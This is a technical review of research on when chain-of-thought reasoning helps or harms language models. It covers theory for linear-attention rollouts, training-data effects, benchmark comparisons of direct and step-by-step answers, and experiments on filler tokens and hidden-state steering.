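| Polynomial gain | α > 1 | τ = τ_c | Falls to zero like 1/√t |
| Saturation | α < 1 | τ > τ_c | Levels off above zero |
| Harm | Any α | 1 < τ < τ_c | Eventually grows exponentially |

Without noise, their formula for the critical value simplifies to

τ_c = 1 + (α + 3)/(α(α − 1)) for α > 1,

which gives 3.5 for α = 2 and about 1.6 for α = 4. A model with 100 weights to infer from 200 examples therefore needs more than 350 training tasks before long rollouts become safe.

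The table shows the share of the initial squared error that remains after each number of steps, calculated from Takanami and Pehlevan's formulas without noise.

| Steps | α = 2, unlimited tasks | α = 4, unlimited tasks | α = 2, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.072 | 0.432 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.031 | 0.340 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.007 | 0.255 |
| 7 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.235 |
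| 8 | 0.027 | 0.001 | 0.240 |

With unlimited tasks and α above 1, the error after many steps is proportional to

t^(−3/2) · [4α/(α + 1)²]ᵗ.

Apart from the polynomial factor, each step multiplies the squared error by 8/9 when α = 2 and by 0.64 when α = 4. With more examples in the prompt, each step therefore reduces the error by a larger factor.

In the last column, the model has seen too few tasks. Seven steps are still much better than one, but the eighth makes the estimate worse, and in the long run the error grows by about 24% per step. At the critical value, the error keeps falling, but halving it requires quadrupling the number of steps.

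In the saturation regime, the prompt has fewer examples than there are weights, so it does not determine them. No method can bring the expected squared error below a share of 1 − α, because nothing in the prompt bears on the remaining directions. With unlimited training tasks, the rollout reaches this limit. With limited tasks and no noise, it levels off at

(1 − α)(τ − 1)/(τ − 2).

For α = 0.5 and τ = 10, this is 0.56 instead of 0.50, because an imperfect A also moves the estimate in directions about which the prompt contains no information.

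### Why the danger peaks at one example per weight

The critical value without noise is 6 for α = 0.5 and 7 for α = 1.5, but it has no upper limit as α approaches 1. The overshooting condition explains this. With unlimited tasks, the model learns a step size of α/(α + 1), and its product with the largest average squared input in any direction is

(√α + 1)²/(α + 1).

The product is 1.8 for α = 4, 1.94 for α = 2 and exactly 2 for α = 1, which is the limit of stability. When it is this close to the limit, small errors in A are enough to push it past.

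More examples can therefore make a long rollout worse. With 6.5 training tasks per weight, a model given 0.5 examples per weight has an error that levels off at 61% of its initial value. With 1.5 examples per weight, the error is lower at first but eventually grows without limit. Noise in the training outputs can make rollouts safer, because training then favours smaller steps. For α = 2, noise with half the variance of the signal lowers the critical value from 3.5 to about 1.65.

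### When to stop

Just below the critical value, Takanami and Pehlevan find that the best number of steps is proportional to

1/(τ_c − τ),

and that the error at that point falls only like one over the square root of the number of steps. Halving the shortfall in training tasks therefore doubles the useful length of the rollout, but it lowers the best achievable error by only about 29%. A model that has seen too few tasks gains more from crossing the threshold than from a well-chosen stopping point.

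Only the decay law for unlimited tasks has a full proof. The formula for limited tasks comes from the cavity method, a technique from statistical physics for calculating how a large random system responds when one example or task is removed. The derivation neglects some random fluctuations without proving that they vanish. The boundaries between the regimes and the stopping rule both rest on an unproved assumption about which singularity of a generating function controls the long-run error. Simulations agreed closely with the formulas, and more closely as D increased, although the simulated error tended to be somewhat higher than predicted in long rollouts.

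Takanami and Pehlevan also trained two models with all attention weights free, one using linear attention and the other softmax attention, on noiseless tasks with 50 weights. In rollouts of 20 steps, both models' error fell, levelled off or rose roughly where the theory predicts. With few training tasks, the error first fell and then rose, and training on more tasks made longer rollouts useful. The softmax model improved more slowly than predicted, perhaps because softmax limits the size of each update. The experiments show that these three regimes do not depend on linear attention, but they provide little evidence about deep networks because both models had a single layer.

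### Fitting the noise

So far, the examples in the test prompt have been exact. Noise in their outputs doesn't move the boundary between stable and unstable rollouts, but it prevents a stable rollout from reaching zero error. For α above 1, its error settles at σ²/(α − 1), where σ² is the noise variance and the signal has variance 1. Least squares has the same error, because a rollout that converges ends at the least-squares solution.

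That solution can be worse than the result of a single step. With α = 2, σ² = 1 and unlimited training tasks, one step leaves 50% of the initial squared error, while a rollout that runs until it settles leaves 100%. The Bayes predictor leaves 41%. The extra steps do harm here because each one brings the estimate closer to the one that best fits the prompt, which also fits the noise.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing*, derive a bound that shows this trade-off. They assume that the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. In one case of their theorem, the bound on the excess error after t steps of size η is proportional to

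1/√(tη) + σ²√(tη)/n

for n examples and weights of unit variance. The first term falls as the estimate approaches the best fit, and the second grows as the estimate picks up noise. The sum is lowest when tη is n/σ², so cleaner or more plentiful examples justify longer rollouts. Averaging many randomly perturbed rollouts can stop the second term from growing, if the perturbations scale with the estimate. Perturbations of constant size bring no such benefit.

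Rollouts can also stall when each step must produce a discrete guess. Chen and colleagues consider a task in which one of d weights is 1 and the rest are 0, and the prompt contains a single noiseless example. The output equals one of the inputs, so a direct method could look for the match. If the model always writes down its most probable guess, it tends to cycle through the same wrong guesses. With ten weights, it finds the right one only about 20% of the time, however many steps it takes. If the model samples its guesses instead, it eventually finds the right one and keeps it, because that guess fits the example. A majority vote over many long sampled rollouts was almost always right.

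### Directions missing from the training data

Takanami and Pehlevan draw their training and test tasks from the same distribution. In *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025) allow the two distributions to differ. They prove that a linear layer trained to answer in one pass learns to take larger steps in directions where the training inputs varied little. This resembles Newton's method, which divides each step by the curvature of the loss, except that the layer uses the curvature from its training data.

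With long prompts, each step multiplies the error in a direction by roughly

1 − (variance in the test inputs)/(variance in the training inputs),

if the two sets of inputs vary along the same directions. Suppose the test variance is 1. If the training variance was 2, the factor is 0.5, which is slower than necessary but safe. If it was 0.4, the factor is −1.5 and every step makes the error larger. The training data must therefore contain more than half the variation that the test data has in each direction.

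Javanmard and colleagues tested this with ten weights. Their training inputs varied ten times as much in one direction as in another, while the test inputs varied equally in all directions. More steps increased the error for both a linear layer and a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer. Longer prompts, which help when training and test inputs match, also increased the error. This is probably because the layer takes smaller steps when it trains on short prompts, which happens to limit the error in directions where the training inputs varied little.

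When the training data covers the test directions, extra steps can make up for shorter training prompts. For example, with ten weights and equal variation in all directions, the paper's bound for long test prompts is about the same whether the model trains on 10 examples per prompt and uses two steps or trains on 30 and uses one.

They also fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on either finding greatest common divisors or an unrelated task about polynomial roots, then tested it on greatest common divisors.

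| Length of the model's chain | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on divisors | Fine-tuned on polynomials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 characters | 30.4% | 75.0% | 29.0% |
| 1,000–2,000 characters | 27.2% | 38.4% | 20.8% |

Training on the wrong task did more harm when chains were long, as expected from the theory. But the models determined the length of their own chains and probably generated longer ones for harder questions, so the comparison does not show that the extra steps caused the errors.

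### Training on the steps themselves

A model can avoid the harmful regime if its training data shows it how to continue from an estimate other than zero. In a follow-up, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, train a similar layer on chains of K gradient-descent steps for each of M tasks. What matters is the combined quantity

φ = M(K − 1)/D.

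The first step of each chain does not count because it starts from zero, so it gives no information about how an update should depend on the current estimate. If α and φ are both above 1, the layer learns gradient descent exactly and can continue it far beyond K steps. For 100 weights, this takes more than 100 tasks with two-step chains, or more than 10 tasks with eleven-step chains. Training on the true weights alone takes more than 350 tasks for a safe rollout at α = 2. It takes more tasks because a single layer can copy a gradient step exactly but cannot reach the true weights in one step, so training on them leaves errors in A.

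With too little chain data, the layer fails in some directions to subtract what it has already added. Suppose the true weight is 3 and the first step adds 0.3. A layer that adds 0.3 at every step reaches the correct value after ten steps, but 6 after twenty and 30 after a hundred. Its squared error eventually grows like t², where t is the number of steps, slower than the exponential growth that overshooting causes.

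For α below 1, the layer needs φ above 1/α to learn gradient descent, and adding chain data can increase the error of long rollouts before reducing it. At low φ, the error grows like t² over a long rollout, and at higher φ it grows exponentially. As φ rises further, the error stays bounded and eventually matches that of gradient descent. In the exponential phase, the layer has learned to use its current estimate but not yet to correct it reliably. Takanami and Pehlevan found a similar pattern when they trained all the weights of one-layer linear and softmax models on two-step chains, with 32 weights and 24 examples per prompt. Long rollouts had fairly low error with little chain data and much higher error with a moderate amount, and they became stable only with more.

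## Do experiments with language models match the theory?

The computational theorems predict that written steps help most on problems that need many operations in a row, and do little for questions that one pass can answer. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, reviewed more than 100 papers and ran 14 models on 20 datasets. They found that chains of thought helped mainly in mathematics and symbolic reasoning, as the theorems predict. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, reports that 95% of the gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

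### Accuracy by number of operations

Kurtulush compared direct answers with chains in three models on five benchmarks. The limit was 32 tokens for direct answers (64 on MATH and 256 for code) and 2,048 for chains. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers without a chain, then with one.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
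| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Intermediate steps raised scores by 54 to 68 points in mathematics and by less than 5 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. However, MMLU and ARC-Challenge are a weak test of the theory, because the models already answered most of the questions correctly without steps and may have seen many of them in training.

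Memorised answers could distort the mathematics results too, so Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K test with new names and numbers in the problems. Generating intermediate steps still raised accuracy by 60 to 65 points. For the largest model, direct accuracy fell by 9.5 points on the new problems and accuracy with steps fell by only 3.6, as expected if the model had memorised some of the original answers.

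Kurtulush also sorted the problems by the number of operations they need, counting calculator steps for GSM8K and equations for MATH. These are the results for Qwen-2.5 32B, in percent:

| Operations | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, chain | MATH, direct | MATH, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2 | 97.9 | 45.5 | 88.3 |
| 2–3 | 53.8 | 94.8 | 31.0 | 88.4 |
| 4–6 | 18.0 | 91.5 | 21.7 | 85.1 |
| 7 or more | 7.1 | 92.9 | 15.4 | 82.7 |

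Direct accuracy falls steeply while accuracy with a chain hardly changes, as the theory predicts, although the last row has only 14 GSM8K problems. But chains also add more than 40 points on problems with a single counted operation, where serial depth should barely matter. Either the count misses many operations, or steps also help in another way, for example by turning an unfamiliar question into familiar ones.

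The theorems also do not explain why the model fails at seven operations. The TC0 limit applies as inputs grow without bound, and a network with 64 layers can do far more than seven steps in sequence. More likely, the model, like those that could not join two facts, never learned to do its task in one pass.

### When steps lower accuracy

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, reported that chains can lower accuracy on tasks where deliberating makes people do worse. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found a few such cases among 25 reasoning tasks. Chains raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 46% to 69% and that of Qwen 2.5 7B from 52% to 77%, but they made both models worse at two tasks:

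- choosing a film similar to four others (from 63% to 53% for Llama and from 66% to 60% for Qwen),
- picking out a humorous edit of an artist's or film's name (from 71% to 62% and from 54% to 51%).

Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that neither task needs steps that build on each other, so a chain adds no useful computation and may lead the model away from a good first answer. In the terms Zhang and colleagues use to split the risk, the chain can introduce errors, and its last question is no easier than the original one. Both models date from 2024, and larger or newer ones may not lose accuracy on the same tasks.

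Kurtulush had also predicted losses on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and an early draft reported large ones, but they came from a scoring error. The scoring program took the first standalone capital letter as the answer, and that letter was usually A when a chain discussed the options in order. With the error fixed, none of the six comparisons showed a loss.

A different error affected HumanEval, the code benchmark. Leftover formatting markers in the output made correct programs crash, which lowered the 32B model's direct score from 62.2% to 15.9%. The final version of the paper still breaks down the results by depth, with direct scores that average 15.9%, so that breakdown is not good evidence for the theory.

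Kurtulush has no explanation for the one large loss that remains, the 7B model's fall from 74.4% to 45.7% on HumanEval. The direct condition allowed enough tokens to write a whole function, so this test compares writing code immediately with explaining it first.

### What one pass can do after the chain is gone

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) apply the TC0 limit to trained models. If someone replaces a model's chain with filler before the model answers, the answer depends on only a fixed number of passes, so its accuracy cannot exceed that of the best constant-depth circuit. He, Fan and colleagues call this maximum accuracy the task's ceiling.

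One test of the theory used the permutation problem, restricted to 60 of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. The model was given a random list of these rearrangements and had to name their product, which is the single rearrangement that results from applying them in order. With 60 possible answers, guessing succeeds 1.7% of the time. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no constant-depth circuit does noticeably better than guessing on long lists.

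Small transformers trained to write every intermediate product were always right on lists of up to 128 permutations. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced the chain, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. This matches the theoretical ceiling, but the same models also fell to the guessing rate on easier groups, including addition modulo 60, which a single pass can do. A model that has learned to take its answer from the chain will fail without it, whether or not the task requires a chain.

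Models trained without chains are a better test of the theory. On lists of 128 items, four-layer networks still added modulo 60 correctly but did no better than chance on the permutation problem. He, Fan and colleagues also measured how far into a list a network could track the product in one pass.

| Layers | Permutations tracked in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

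These networks received the correct product at every position during training, so a lack of feedback does not explain why they failed. The deepest network tracked about 14 permutations per layer, so it must have combined many of them in parallel.

Other results do not follow from the theory. Four-layer networks failed completely even when their chains skipped only every other product. Yet such a network can combine about 30 permutations in one pass, so the failure comes from training.

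Larger models failed on lists far too short for the depth limit to matter. He, Fan and colleagues described the task to Qwen3 models as a series of rotations of an object and listed the effect of each rotation in the prompt. With a full chain, the 32B model was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without a chain, no model scored above 3%, even after four rotations. They did equally badly on the easier groups, where a single pass is enough in principle.

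### A threshold that moves

He, Fan and colleagues also measured how well recent models do mathematics without their written reasoning. They took four models trained to reason, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, replaced each finished chain of reasoning with filler and forced an immediate answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the models scored between 13% and 33% without the chain, and the largest model did best. The chain added another 52 to 60 percentage points, and this gain was about the same across model sizes.

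Without its chain of thought, Qwen3-32B solved about a third of MATH-500 but none of the problems from AIME, a harder contest. Its score on the 2024 AIME was 82 points lower than with the chain. The model's limit without intermediate steps therefore lies somewhere between the two levels of difficulty.

A better model raises that limit. Suppose a model can do six operations in one pass and its successor can do twelve. The successor can solve a ten-operation problem without a chain, but still needs one for a thirty-operation problem. On a fixed benchmark, the gain from steps may shrink as more of the problems fall below the limit. In Kurtulush's tests, the gain on MATH fell from 67.5 points for the 7B Qwen model to 55.4 for the 32B one. The gain can grow again on harder problems, so such a decline does not show that steps are becoming unnecessary.

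Single-pass ability can also depend on the text around the question. In the forum post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately. It got 45% right, and 51% when meaningless text, such as a list of numbers, came before the answer. Models released before 2024 had gained nothing from filler. The theory allows for such a gain, but a model has to learn to use the extra positions.

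A model might also reach its answer early in the chain and not need the remaining steps. He, Fan and colleagues tested this by cutting off Qwen3-32B's chains on the 2024 AIME problems and making it answer immediately.

| Part of the chain kept | Correct answers | Chains that already stated the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The model rarely answered correctly before the answer appeared in the text, so most of the chain was necessary on these problems. Shuffling the sentences of a complete chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. This agrees with Wang and Wei's experiment and makes sense if the model only has to find the sentence that states the answer.

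### Changing one hidden state

Mehrafarin and Konstas raised accuracy without asking for a chain at all. They changed one hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer passes on at one position in the text. For each question, they proceeded as follows:

1. They had the model write a chain and saved its hidden state at every token, from a layer near the end of the network.
2. They ran the direct prompt again for each saved state, putting that state in place of the prompt's own last one. If the model then gave the correct answer, they labelled the state a success, and otherwise a failure.
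3. They averaged the successful states and subtracted half the average of the failed ones, which gives a direction.
4. They turned the direct prompt's last state to point in this direction, kept its length the same and let the model answer.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 52% |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| Direct prompt with the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
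| Direct prompt with a direction averaged over the task | 46% | 50% |

With a separate direction for each question, the model wrote about 19 tokens on average, compared with about 200 in a chain. Llama also correctly answered 64% of the questions it had got wrong both directly and with a chain, and Qwen correctly answered 70% of its own.

These results do not show that the models could already solve the questions in one pass, because the labels in step 2 depend on the correct answer and the direction may contain that answer. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", the successful states are the ones that make the model say "yes", and the failed states mostly make it say "no". A direction from the failed states towards the successful ones will then push the model to "yes", even if none of the states has anything to do with solving the question.

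Of the 25 tasks, 22 are multiple-choice or have only two possible answers, so a direction needs to contain very little information to reveal the answer. For Llama, there were about 185 states to try per question, and at least one worked for 96% of questions. Labelling the states according to a chosen wrong answer could test for this leak. If the resulting direction produced that answer just as reliably, the gain would come from the labels.

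The saved states also come from inside a chain, after the model has written some or all of the intermediate steps. Moving such a state into the direct prompt can carry over results that took many forward passes to compute.

The other three tasks have numerical answers, which are harder to give away this way, and the model went back to writing steps. On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy rose from 9% to 86%, but it wrote 39 tokens on average, including working such as "$21 + $50 = $71". Its normal chains used 179 tokens and reached 85%. This suggests that much of the wording in a chain is unnecessary, but not that the model can skip the calculation.

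Nobody can yet use the method on a question whose answer is unknown. The averaged directions did not help, even on the questions they came from. When Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt, accuracy stayed at the level of direct answering.

### Questions about pictures

If written steps supply computation, they should help less when a model misperceives its input. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all models, and extra reasoning improved perception far less than it improved work with text and symbols.

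The data-processing argument offers one explanation. If a model encodes a picture once and then writes its chain from the encoding, the chain cannot restore a detail that the encoding lost. For instance, if the encoding omits the steam above one mug, even a careful count of the steaming mugs will be wrong. Zooming in on the original picture could help, because it adds information that the encoding lacks.

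Lost detail cannot be the whole explanation, however. The five best models each succeeded at least once in four tries on every family of related questions, so they can often perceive what they need, but not reliably. Kelly and colleagues also chose their starting questions from ones that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the 73% figure reflects those models' weaknesses more than the difficulty of pictures in general.

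*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern in 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models at visual puzzles. The model misperceived what the picture showed in 53% of the failures, and made a mistake inferring what it did not show directly, such as hidden quantities, in 41%. It had the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion in only 5%, so better deduction could fix few of the failures.

### Practice and computation

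A model's direct answers may be poor because it has had little training in giving them. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning models for answers that follow a chain, so a model is in an unfamiliar situation when an experiment erases its chain and forces it to answer. He, Fan and colleagues' theorem limits how well a model can do without the chain, but a score below that limit may reflect this unfamiliarity as well as the model's ability.

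The effect does not seem large for mathematics. Without its chain, Qwen3-32B scored 33% on MATH-500, close to the 32% that Qwen-2.5 32B, an older model without a separate reasoning phase, scored on MATH when answering directly. Training a model to answer directly does not close the gap either. Kurtulush cites a 2021 experiment in which Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The model scored 20.6% when trained to write steps and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer.

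Writing steps also uses more computation than answering directly, and Kurtulush notes that the benchmark results cannot separate the effect of the steps from the effect of the extra computation. A model does about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. For a rough estimate, suppose a MATH question takes 150 tokens to state, a chain takes 600 and a direct answer takes 10. The 7B model then needs about 10.5 trillion operations with a chain, and the 32B model needs about 10.2 trillion without one. With nearly the same computation, the small model with steps gets 84% of the problems right and the large model without them gets 32%. The small model takes longer because it must write its 600 tokens one after another.
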